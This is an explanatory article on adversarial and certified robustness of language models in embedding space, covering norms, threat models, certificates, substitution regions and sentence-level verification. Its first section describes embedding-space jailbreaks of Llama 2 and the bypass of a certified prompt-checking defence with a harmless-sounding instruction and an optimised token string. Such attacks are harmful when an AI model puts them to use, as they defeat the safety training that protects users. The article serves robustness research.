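# Adversarial and certified robustness of language models in embedding space

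## What is a word embedding, and what does it mean to perturb one?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Arithmetic cannot run on words, so the model replaces each piece of text with a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and computes only with vectors from then on. This vector is called an embedding, and all possible vectors of the same length make up the embedding space.

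Research on adversarial robustness studies whether an attacker can make a model fail by changing its input. Research on certified robustness aims to prove that no change within stated limits can do so. Both apply to embedding vectors as well as to wording, though most people think of them in terms of wording. For vectors, the questions are how far the numbers must move before the model's answer changes, and whether anyone can prove that no smaller move would change it.

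### From a sentence to its vectors

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the words "Thanks for all the" to show how a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, turns text into embeddings. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an index in that vocabulary, and here the four indices are 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model then copies the rows with those indices from its embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a token embedding, a list of numbers that had 512 entries in the original transformer. The token "thanks" always gets row 5, regardless of the surrounding words.

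The same lookup can be written as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding matrix. The one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the index of the token being looked up and 0 everywhere else, so the product is that token's row of the matrix. Writing the lookup this way shows where the discrete part of the model ends. The multiplication takes only one-hot vectors, one per token, and turns each into a list of real numbers, and the rest of the network will accept any such list.

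The model also has to record the order of the tokens. In the simplest design, it adds to each token's embedding a vector that depends on the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. In each layer, a mechanism called attention forms weighted sums of the vectors at different positions, and a second component transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is the only component that carries information from one position to another.

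After one or more layers, the vector at each position is a contextual embedding, or hidden state. In the textbook's sentence about a walk along a pond and the trees on its bank, "bank" has the same token embedding as it would in a sentence about loans. Its contextual embedding is different because attention has mixed in information from "pond". After the last layer, the model turns the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

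To perturb an embedding e means to add a vector r to it after the lookup, so that the rest of the network receives e + r instead of e. Perturbing only the third token's embedding affects only the third position until the first attention layer, where the change spreads to other positions. In a model that works from left to right, it spreads only to later positions.

### Why text is awkward and vectors are not

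One can brighten every pixel of a photograph slightly without anyone noticing, but text has no equivalent because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "great". In formal terms, a set of one-hot vectors admits no infinitesimal change, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) note in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Any two of these vectors are exactly √2 apart, whether their tokens are synonyms or opposites, so the distance between them carries no information about meaning either.

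Tokens also have no gradients, which hinders an attacker just as much. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number increases, and standard software computes all these rates in one backward pass. A token index has no such rate because it only identifies an entry in the vocabulary, and there is nothing between token 4000 and token 4001.

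An attacker on text can still take the gradient at a token's embedding, but the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of that point, and the next real token may lie well outside it. The attacker therefore has to test candidate replacements on the model. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares random with worst-case token changes, uses the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens and then runs the model on the candidates. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), gradient-guided token swaps range from HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers, to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 attack on chat models.

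Neither obstacle applies to vectors, but e + r need not be the embedding of any token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) perturbed embeddings and then looked up the nearest token to each perturbed vector. The vectors had moved measurably in every task, but the nearest token was always the original one, so the recovered text was unchanged.

### Measuring the size of a change

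To say that a perturbation is small, we need a measure of its length, called a norm. For example, a perturbation of an embedding with only two numbers could be r = (0.3, −0.4).

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign: 0.4.

A limit on the ℓ2 norm restricts the combined size of the changes to all entries, while a limit on the ℓ∞ norm restricts the change to each entry separately. The difference is slight for a vector with two entries but large for one with 512. If every entry may move by 0.4, the ℓ2 length of the change can reach 0.4 × √512, or about 9. The largest distance that a perturbation may cover is its radius, written ε, which can be interpreted only when the norm is known.

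The size of a perturbation also has to be judged against the scale of the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues noticed that a model could make any fixed perturbation harmless by learning enormous embeddings, so they rescaled theirs to unit variance. They applied the limit to all the word vectors of a text joined end to end. For film reviews averaging 239 words, one of the radii they used was 5.0. If the perturbation is spread evenly, each word can move by about 0.3, while a typical rescaled vector has a length of about 16. An attacker could also apply the whole 5.0 to one word.

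The two-number example also shows what a gradient is good for. Suppose the gradient of the loss at some embedding is g = (3, −4). For a small perturbation r the loss rises by roughly the sum of products g·r, and among all perturbations with ℓ2 norm at most ε this sum is largest for

r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂,

where ‖g‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of g, here 5. With ε = 0.5 the formula gives r = (0.3, −0.4), and the loss rises by about 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5. Now take (0.4, 0.3), which is just as long. The sum is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and to this approximation nothing happens, because the vector stands at a right angle to the gradient. In two dimensions that is a coincidence. In a space of many dimensions, as Miyato and colleagues remark, an average random vector is nearly at a right angle to the gradient. With 512 numbers it typically achieves about one twenty-third of the effect of the best perturbation of equal length.

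This is why testing with random noise reveals little about what an attacker could do. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared random noise with optimised changes on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For one network, optimised changes averaging 0.065 per pixel caused an error on every image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused none, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images.

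### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example". Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that made the classifier assign that label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also describes adversarial examples in terms of small changes, using a photograph that the network correctly labels as a panda and a visually identical one that it labels as something else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which contains the glossary of the American standards institute NIST, does not require the change to be small. It counts any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Language models need this wider definition because a hostile prompt does not have to resemble any other input.

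The perturbation set of an input x is the set of all changed inputs that an attacker may use. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) writes it as a neighbourhood B(x, ε) with a budget ε. For embeddings, this is commonly the set of all vectors within distance ε of the original. For words, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives each word a substitution set, a short list of similar words, and lets the attacker choose from each list independently. Because the choices multiply, the median film review in their data had 10³¹ permitted variants. Checking all of them at a billion per second would take about 300 trillion years.

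The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can access, what they may change and by how much, and what counts as success. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) lists what a threat model for chat models must specify: the hidden instructions that precede the user's text, the part of the prompt open to attack, the kinds of input (text alone, or images and sound as well), the response the attacker wants, the number of tokens they may change, and whether they work on text or embeddings. Schwinn and colleagues warn that a defence built for a narrow threat model is likely to break under a looser one.

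An attack on embeddings usually requires white-box access, which lets the attacker read the model's parameters and compute gradients. The attacker also needs a way to pass vectors to the model without using the tokeniser. With what Vassilev and colleagues call query access, an attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs.

With chat models, the attacker usually aims for a jailbreak, an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. The NIST glossary describes jailbreaks as something a user does by prompting, but research on embeddings also uses the term for attacks on vectors. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal. How meaningful this rate is depends on the goal. Schwinn and colleagues reached 100% against Llama 2, a 2023 model whose parameters anyone could download, with fewer than nine passes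 through the network on average and no limit on how far the embeddings could move. They counted an attempt as successful if the model produced the agreeable opening they had optimised for. They report that the model sometimes went on to repeat one phrase over and over, and this useless output still counted as a success.

### What an attack proves, and what a certificate proves

*DeepFool* (2015), a paper on image classifiers, defines a classifier's robustness at a point as the size ρ of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Computing ρ exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, but a successful attack gives an upper bound on it and a certificate gives a lower bound.

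An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.5 shows that ρ is at most 0.5. This is only an upper bound, because the search may have missed a shorter perturbation that also works. A failed attack gives no bound, because the failure may lie with the search. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some radius, say 0.1, changes the result, so it shows that ρ is greater than 0.1. (Methods based on random noise give a statistical statement with a known confidence instead of a strict proof.) Together, the attack and the certificate place ρ between 0.1 and 0.5, and a better attack or a tighter proof can narrow this range.

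The same logic applies to accuracy over a whole test set. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right, an attack overturns 300 of those, and a certificate covers 450. The classifier's accuracy under attack is 60%, which measures its empirical robustness, meaning its resistance to the attacks that someone tried. Its certified accuracy is 45%. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the two, because the attack failed on 150 reviews that the certificate doesn't cover.

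Jia and colleagues prove robustness by computing a set of outcomes that contains everything the permitted changes could produce, and may contain others. If every outcome in the set is correct, the model is robust. If some are wrong, they may be outcomes that no permitted change of wording would produce, so a missing certificate is not evidence that the model is weak.

Empirical claims of robustness have a poor record. According to Schwinn and colleagues, later evaluations found flaws in most newly proposed defences, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defence was proposed. This is a strong reason to want proofs, but a proof covers only its own perturbation set. Schwinn and colleagues also examined a certified defence for chat models in which a second model checks every fragment of a prompt and blocks the prompt if any fragment is a harmful instruction. They bypassed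 it by using a harmless-sounding instruction and an optimised string of tokens to elicit the harmful output. The proof was correct, but it assumed that attackers must state their request openly.

### A short history

The study of adversarial examples in deep networks began with image classifiers and the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another trained on different data. In 2016 Miyato and colleagues applied the idea to text by perturbing word vectors during training, which made classifiers more accurate on ordinary reviews and news. They said it was not meant as a defence, since a perturbed vector matches no word and an adversary presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. In 2019 Jia and colleagues produced certificates of robustness to word substitution, which they proved using bounds on word vectors. By 2023 developers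 were releasing open-weight chat models, whose parameters anyone can download, and Schwinn and colleagues attacked the embeddings of one directly. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can reach its embedding layer, so the assumption Miyato and colleagues made about adversaries no longer held for these models.

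## Which regions of embedding space correspond to changes of wording?

A certificate over embeddings covers every vector in a region, but the embeddings of real texts are isolated points. For text, the certificate therefore covers only the wordings whose embeddings lie inside the region. Researchers use regions of several shapes, which differ in the wordings they contain and in how much space they contain that corresponds to no wording.

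### The shapes

Take a text of L words and suppose that each word is a single token. Write φ(w) for the token embedding of a word w. At each position, let x be the original word and S its substitution set, which includes x itself. The common shapes are these:

- The finite set of substitute embeddings contains φ(w) for every w in S and nothing else.
- The convex hull of that set contains every weighted average of its vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For three words in a plane, the hull is the triangle with the words at its corners.
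- The smallest axis-aligned box runs, in each coordinate, from the lowest value among the substitutes to the highest. Jia and colleagues compute their certificates from this box.
- A ball around the token contains every vector within distance ε of φ(x). It makes no use of S.
- One ball around the whole sequence limits the combined change: if rᵢ is the perturbation at position i, then ‖r₁‖² + … + ‖r_L‖² may not exceed ε².

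The hull contains the finite set, and the box contains the hull. A ball around the token also contains the hull if it is wide enough to reach the farthest substitute. In the ℓ∞ norm, such a ball is itself a box with equal sides, so it also contains the smallest box around the substitutes, but in the ℓ2 norm, corners of that box can lie outside the ball.

With hulls, boxes or token balls, the attacker picks a point at each position independently, so the region for the text consists of all combinations of these points. In a sequence ball, the positions share one perturbation budget. For a text of L tokens, a sequence ball of radius ε lies inside the combination of token balls of radius ε, which lies inside a sequence ball of radius ε√L.

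### Why use a continuous region?

If each word in a 20-word sentence has 8 substitutes, there are 9 choices at every position, counting the original word, and 9²⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁹) possible texts, far too many to check one by one. A network combines the positions nonlinearly, so the worst choice at one position depends on the choices at the others. If the model's score were instead a sum of one term per word, one could find the worst choice at each position separately, with 20 × 9 = 180 evaluations.

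A box replaces the list of texts with two numbers per coordinate. Jia and colleagues start from word vectors with 300 entries, so the boxes for the 20-word sentence take 20 × 300 × 2 = 12,000 numbers. A computer can pass these through the network layer by layer to obtain bounds on the output. If these bounds rule out a change of label, all 9²⁰ texts keep the same label.

The price is that the proof must also hold for all the vectors between the words, which no text produces.

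### Four words in a plane

To see how the shapes differ, suppose embeddings have two entries, v₁ and v₂, and a sentiment classifier labels a word positive when the score 2v₁ − v₂ − 0.8 is above zero.

| Word | Embedding | ℓ2 distance from "good" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.2) | 0 | 1.0 |
| great | (1.2, 0.5) | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| fine | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| bad | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.32 | 1.1 |

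A ball around "good" must have a radius of 0.41 to reach both synonyms, and at that radius it also contains "bad", which is 0.32 away. The score changes fastest in the direction (2, −1), by √5 or about 2.24 per unit of distance. The score is 1.0 at "good", so it cannot fall to zero within a distance of 1.0/2.24, or about 0.45. The classifier therefore has a certificate of radius 0.45 around "good", which covers "great" and "fine" as intended but also guarantees that the classifier classifies "bad" as positive.

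Better training cannot fix this unless the embeddings change. A classifier that gives "good" and "bad" different labels must have a certified radius below 0.32 around "good", and a ball that small does not include "great" either.

The box does better here because it excludes "bad". It runs from 0.6 to 1.2 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second, and the second coordinate of "bad" is −0.1. A different classifier, which uses v₂ alone as its score, correctly labels "good", "great" and "fine" positive and "bad" negative. Its score is at least 0.1 everywhere in the box, so its certificate covers both synonyms of "good". By contrast, its certified ball around "good" has a radius of only 0.2 and contains no other word.

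The box can also fail to yield a certificate when every word in it scores above zero. The original score, 2v₁ − v₂ − 0.8, is positive for all three words here, but it is −0.1 at the box's corner (0.6, 0.5), which combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "great" and corresponds to no word. The hull would yield a certificate because a linear score on a triangle is lowest at one of the corners, and the lowest corner is "fine" with 0.3. The hull has an area of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the box and 0.53 for the ball of radius 0.41.

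The amount of wasted space in the box depends on the direction of the axes. If we rotate them so that one is parallel to the line from "fine" to "great", the area of the smallest box falls from 0.24 to 0.10, and the lowest score inside it rises from −0.1 to 0.3, which is enough to certify the prediction. Jia and colleagues use this effect by passing each word's vector through a small layer before computing the box. They train this layer together with the classifier, and the training favours vectors whose hull nearly fills its box.

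### Regions that contain antonyms

The position of "bad" in the example is invented, but the problem occurs in real embeddings. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, and methods that learn a word's vector from the words around it tend to put such pairs close together. A ball is defined only by distance, so it cannot be used to separate neighbours with the same meaning from neighbours with the opposite meaning.

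Jia and colleagues therefore took their substitutes from a different set of word vectors than the one their classifier takes as input. Other researchers had adjusted these vectors to push antonyms apart. Jia and colleagues allowed each word up to 8 nearest neighbours within a distance limit, then used a language model to remove substitutes that made the text much less probable. They cite earlier work in which human judges found that texts altered under similar rules kept their original label.

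This earlier work let the attacker change one word at a time and recomputed the permitted neighbours from the altered text. One substitution could then allow or rule out others, which makes it hard to define what the attacker may do. Jia and colleagues instead define each position's list of neighbours from the original text, so the lists stay fixed and each position can have its own box.

The lists determine which words count as similar in meaning, and the box only has to enclose them. A word that is not on the list can still fall inside the box, but only if it lies between the bounds in all 300 coordinates. Errors in the list are a more direct problem. If a word's antonym is on the list, a certificate for the box requires the same label for both words, as the ball did in the example.

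A sequence ball makes the antonym problem worse for longer texts. Suppose each of 20 words has a synonym at distance 0.41. Replacing all of them requires a sequence radius of 0.41 × √20, or about 1.8. The same ball lets an attacker move a single word by 1.8 and leave the rest unchanged, and that is nearly six times the distance from "good" to "bad". Keeping the radius at 0.41 would prevent such a large move, but it would allow only one of these synonym replacements in the whole sentence.

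### Regions that contain no other word

A smaller radius excludes antonyms, but it can also exclude every text except the original. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed the ℓ∞ distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small transformer, to its nearest neighbor. The median distance was 0.106, 80% of the distances were between 0.072 and 0.134, and the smallest was 0.030.

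Zhang and colleagues used radii of 0.001 to 0.002 in their BERT-tiny experiments. The larger radius is about 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens and about 2% of the median distance. At that radius, they certified the model's output on 95 of 100 sentences from SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. None of those 95 certificates covers a change of wording, because no ball contains a second token. They state that their radii concern continuous attacks, not word substitutions, and that earlier work on verifying transformers used the same kind of region.

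Zhang and colleagues also tested regions built from real wordings. A transformer layer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, and the researchers checked whether the position to which a head gives the most weight stays the same throughout a region. On the ball of radius 0.002, two heads of BERT-tiny passed every test. On regions spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, the certified share ranged across three sets of paraphrases from 43% to 57% for one head and from 0% to 57% for the other. Three sets are too few to rank the heads, but they show that the perfect results on the ball did not carry over to paraphrases.

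A region of embedding space that contains only one token can still contain vectors that change what a model does. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* provides evidence from Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks. The perturbations that never changed the nearest token had an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 for the whole input and moved each token's embedding by less than 0.01 on average. The nearest token was not close to changing, since each perturbed embedding's cosine similarity to its original token was at least 0.07 higher than to any other token.

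In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on the tasks one after another and then used gradients to attack its input embeddings. Average performance fell from 53 to 32 points on a scale that combines accuracy with a measure of overlap between generated and reference text. The nearest-token check used different perturbations, computed in a single step, and a stronger attack may concentrate more of its perturbation on one token. Still, the results suggest that a model's behaviour can change well before the vectors come near another word.

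A proof for a very small ball is therefore worth having, though only against an attacker who can supply vectors directly.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, asked which token swaps are small enough for a model to tolerate. Their starting point was that large models keep their benchmark scores when random noise shifts all their parameters slightly. A token swap changes the embedding layer's output vector, and a change to that layer's parameters could have the same effect. They therefore treated the distance between two token embeddings as the size of a parameter change.

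Let p be the model's average score, between 0 and 1, under parameter noise of standard deviation σ. For a set of swaps, let D be the square root of the sum of the squared distances between the old and new embeddings. They estimate that after the swaps the average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On a safety benchmark they use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight chat model. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the estimate drops to 0.5 when D reaches 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. All the swaps in a prompt have to share that distance.

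Chen and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of swaps have a negligible effect. Their examples are punctuation marks, special tokens, and tokens that differ by a leading space, such as "hi" with and without one, which few readers would call changes of wording. The analysis considers only the first layer, and Chen and colleagues present it as a heuristic rather than a certificate. It also gives only a lower bound on the score, so many swaps that the formula does not cover may have a negligible effect too.

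### Budgets measured by meaning

Both problems come from using raw distance to measure similarity in meaning. One remedy is to adjust the embeddings so that distance reflects meaning better. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this by training word vectors to bring synonyms together. For each word, the method finds the largest difference from any synonym in each coordinate, and training reduces the sum of these differences. The sum measures how far the box around the synonyms extends from the word.

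Training that only pulled synonyms together could pull the whole vocabulary together, because chains of synonyms connect words that are not synonyms. Wang and colleagues therefore also push a random sample of other words away, up to a maximum distance. They measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates.

In the four-word example, the largest differences between "good" and its synonyms are 0.4 and 0.3, so the sum to reduce is 0.7. The distance from "good" to "bad" on the same measure is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. No point in the box is farther from "good" than this sum, so the box must exclude "bad" once the sum is smaller than the distance to "bad".

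When Wang and colleagues added the new embeddings to a training method based on boxes, certified accuracy rose from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2. With the new embeddings and one pass of ordinary training, a classifier reached 72.37% certified accuracy on IMDB. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the positions of the words in embedding space.

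Wang and colleagues trained and tested on synonyms from the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues, so these gains concern listed synonyms, although they report that the method also works well for substitutions not used in training. Their training makes it easier to enclose the synonyms in a small region, and a region built from the list always contains other wordings. The training gives weaker protection against antonyms because it pushes away a random sample of words. It moves "bad" away from "good" only when the sample includes "bad", and with no more force than it would apply to "table".

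Word-level regions all keep the number of tokens fixed and compare texts position by position, so a paraphrase that adds a word or changes the order of a sentence can fall outside every one of them. Rearranging the vectors cannot remove this limit. Chen and colleagues note a similar limit for their bound, which does not cover odd capitalisation that makes the tokeniser split a word differently.

A second remedy avoids this by comparing whole texts. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) measures the budget with a second encoder, a separate model that turns each sentence into one vector of length 1. A paraphrase is within the budget η if its vector lies within distance η of the original's vector. Because the vectors have length 1, a budget of 0.5 is equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.875. Paraphrases within the budget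 can have any number of words, and all of them are real texts.

The attacker then looks for changes that the second encoder barely registers but that move the target model's vector a long way. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse this by treating small changes of wording as continuous directions u. If the matrices B and A describe how strongly the second encoder and the target respond to each direction, the attacker's problem is to

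maximise uᵀAu subject to uᵀBu ≤ η².

Under the linear approximation, the target's vector can move by at most η√λ\*, where λ\* is the largest value of the ratio uᵀAu / uᵀBu.

For example, suppose a unit step in either of two directions moves the target's vector by 1. The same step moves the second encoder's vector by 1 in the first direction but by only 0.1 in the second. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can move the target by 0.1 in the first direction and by 1 in the second, so λ\* is 100. If the second encoder did not respond to a direction at all, λ\* would be infinite, and the attacker could move the target without using any of the budget. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small constant to B so that moving in any direction uses some of the budget.

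If λ\* is high, the target may be too sensitive to a harmless change of wording, or the second encoder may be failing to detect a real change of meaning. If the second encoder places "profits rose" close to "profits fell", the budget includes the opposite meaning, just as the ball around "good" did. The method therefore handles antonyms only as well as the second encoder distinguishes their meanings.

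The continuous approximation can also produce regions too small to contain other texts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested their theory on 190 sentences that FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, had classified correctly. In one version of the test, they replaced each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which is a point in the convex hull of the token embeddings. When the original token had 99.994% of the weight, the linear approximation became inaccurate at budgets far smaller than any genuine paraphrase would need. To study the linear approximation's accuracy, they had to lower the original token's weight to about 42%, at which point the input is no longer close to any sentence.

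They also worked with real paraphrases, usually about 35 per sentence, and set the budget in proportion to the typical distance between a sentence and its paraphrases. This is better than choosing a raw radius because it keeps the budget on the scale of actual rewording. The linear theory predicted more label changes than the paraphrases produced. Some of the gap may come from the linear approximation and some from the small number of paraphrases.

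Even if none of the 35 paraphrases changes the label, the classifier may still fail on others unless every point in the region is close to one of the 35. The number of paraphrases needed to cover the region this closely grows exponentially with the number of directions. With 32 directions, the smallest number used in the mixture experiments, halving the gaps between paraphrases would take about 2³² (four billion) times as many paraphrases.

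## What changes when a word's vector depends on its context?

The word "bat" has the same token embedding in "She swung the bat" and "She fed the bat", even though its meaning differs. Its contextual embeddings differ between the two sentences from the first attention layer onwards. A region built around a single word's vector therefore describes the model's input but not what happens deeper in the network.

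### How one replaced word moves the others

Treat the second sentence as the first with one word replaced: an attacker has changed "swung" to "fed". Before the first attention layer, only the second of the four vectors has changed. The layer then computes a new vector for each position i. Leaving out the learned matrices that a real layer also applies, the new vector is

hᵢ = eᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ eⱼ,

where eⱼ is the vector entering the layer at position j. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The layer derives them from a score sᵢⱼ for each pair of positions:

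aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

Suppose each embedding has two entries, with "swung" at (1, 0), "fed" at (0, 1), "bat" at (0.5, 0.5), and "She" and "the" at zero. In the original sentence, suppose the position of "bat" gives weight 0.4 to the verb, 0.4 to itself and 0.1 to each of the other words. The new vector for "bat" is then (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1.1, 0.7).

If the weights stayed the same, replacing the verb with "fed" would change this vector to (0.7, 1.1). But the replacement also changes the score between "bat" and the verb, which appears in the denominator of every weight at that position. If the verb's weight rises to 0.5, the other three shrink by a sixth and the vector becomes about (0.67, 1.17). That is 0.64 away from the original vector, although the attacker did not change the word "bat".

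In a left-to-right model, the vectors for "the" and "bat" move, but the vector for "She" does not. In a model that reads in both directions, such as BERT, the vector for "She" moves too. Reading direction also determines which ambiguities a vector can reflect. A left-to-right model gives "bat" the same vector in "The bat broke" and "The bat slept" at every layer, because the word that distinguishes the two meanings comes later.

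The second attention layer receives changed vectors at every position the first layer affected, so its attention scores can change even between two words that the attacker did not modify.

Context changes the regions from the previous section. In a 20-word text with 9 choices for each word, each position has 9 possible vectors at the input layer. After one attention layer of a left-to-right model, the last position can have up to 9²⁰ vectors, one for each wording. The positions also stop being independent, so a separate region for each would allow the "swung" version of the verb's vector alongside the "fed" version of the vector for "bat", a combination that neither sentence produces. A proof can start from separate word regions, but it has to calculate what they become in each later layer.

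### Three places to define a perturbation

The earliest place to define a region is the token embeddings. A region there covers word replacements at each position, and a guarantee for it covers the whole network that follows. One can check whether a text produces the perturbed vectors by comparing each vector with the rows of the embedding matrix. If every vector matches a row, the corresponding tokens spell out a text, although the tokeniser might split that text differently if someone typed it in. The region doesn't account for context, so the distance from "bat" to "club" is the same in both example sentences, even though the replacement makes sense only in the first.

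Researchers can also perturb the hidden states of a chosen layer. The two uses of "bat" have different vectors there, so a region can include one sense and exclude the other. A perturbation there can also represent the combined effect of changing several words, and some training methods use it this way. However, the resulting guarantee covers only the layers after the chosen one, and it does not establish which hidden states real sentences can produce.

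Almost no perturbed hidden state comes from a text, because the hidden states of real texts are isolated points here too. A perturbation of only one position is especially unlikely to match a text, because replacing a word normally changes the hidden states at later positions too. For a left-to-right model, one can look for an exact match by trying every token at the first position, keeping any that fit, then moving to the second. This search doesn't find the text whose hidden states are nearest to the perturbed ones.

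The third place is a single vector for the whole sentence, the kind that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used to compare paraphrases. An encoder produces it by combining the hidden states, for example by averaging them, and a separate classifier takes it as input. The vector can represent a paraphrase of any length, but it doesn't show which word changed, and a proof about the classifier doesn't cover the encoder. Most points in this space don't correspond to a sentence either, and there is no table for looking up sentence vectors.

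### Length, context and scale

Replacing a word with a synonym can change the number of vectors as well as their values. Suppose a tokeniser stores "film" as one token but splits "flick" into two. With 512 numbers per token, a four-token sentence grows from 2,048 numbers to 2,560, so one list can't be subtracted from the other to measure the perturbation. Every token after the extra one also shifts by one position and gets a different position vector. Misspellings cause the same problem when the tokeniser splits an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces.

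*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) gives variable length as one reason a fast certification method for images doesn't transfer directly to text. The method bounds how quickly a classifier's output can change with its input, and it assumes that all inputs lie in one vector space. The paper instead limits the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. This distance can handle changes in length, but it compares only spelling, so "good" is one replacement away from "food".

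Acceptable substitutes also depend on the sentence and on the task. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) mention in *NLP Verification* that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another. The same change would leave most film reviews positive. In their own data, Casadio and colleagues allowed "not" to be added to a question about whether someone is a chatbot, because the result is still a question about identity. They didn't allow it for medical queries, where "pain when straightening knee" would become "no pain when straightening knee".

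The third complication is scale. Multiplying a layer's outputs by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's answers unchanged, but a perturbation between the two layers then has to be ten times as long to have the same effect. A radius from one layer or model is therefore of little use for judging another.

Differences between real encoders can be large. Casadio and colleagues built boxes around the embeddings of altered versions of the same sentences. Two encoders derived from GPT models produced boxes with volumes 52 to 55 orders of magnitude greater than those from Sentence-BERT, a smaller encoder with 22 million parameters. If all the boxes had 30 dimensions, as in the main experiments, the sides of the larger boxes were typically 54 to 68 times as long.

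Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but the similarity between two sentences still depends on the encoder. When Casadio and colleagues kept only rephrasings with a similarity above 0.6 to the original, they retained 67% of the rephrased questions about being a robot with Sentence-BERT and 82% with the largest encoder.

According to *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), training that packs word embeddings more tightly can reduce the radius a verifier can prove, while the distances between related words stay roughly the same. Related words can then fall outside the certified radius.

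### Building regions around whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues start from the requirement that a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine whenever someone asks, however they word the question. Their first dataset has 6,800 sentences, half of which call for disclosure. The second has 2,917 queries, and the aim is to recognise the medical ones so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice.

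Some researchers use the term "embedding gap" to mean that most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, even though every sentence has a vector. The term also covers encoder errors, such as placing two sentences with different meanings close together.

To build a region, the researchers start with a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and alter it in six ways. They delete a word, repeat a word, change the word order, add a negation, switch a verb between singular and plural, and change the tense. Sentence-BERT turns the original and the six altered versions into seven vectors. According to *ANTONIO* (2023), a description of the software, each vector has 384 entries. The researchers reduce these to 30, rotate the data so that the axes follow the directions in which the sentences vary most, and draw the smallest box that contains the seven points.

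Each point in this box stands for a whole sentence, not a single word. A classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units predicts from the 30 numbers whether the sentence belongs to the class of interest. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label at every point in the box.

Nearly all of these points lie away from the sentences that define the box. Seven points span at most six directions, so their convex hull has no volume in a 30-dimensional space, and all of the box's volume lies outside it. Casadio and colleagues would prefer hulls but consider them too computationally demanding in so many dimensions.

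### Do new wordings fall inside?

A proof about a region is useful only if the vectors of people's sentences fall inside it, so Casadio and colleagues report two measures. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof, and generalisability is the share of new sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region. They made the new sentences by altering the original ones again, applying each type of change four times at random places. This gave 144,500 sentences for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical queries.

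The table gives their results for a classifier with ordinary training. The verifier was ERAN, which computes approximate bounds. For the medical boxes in the third row, the altered versions came from Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences.

| Region | Robot: regions proved | Robot: new sentences inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube of radius 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
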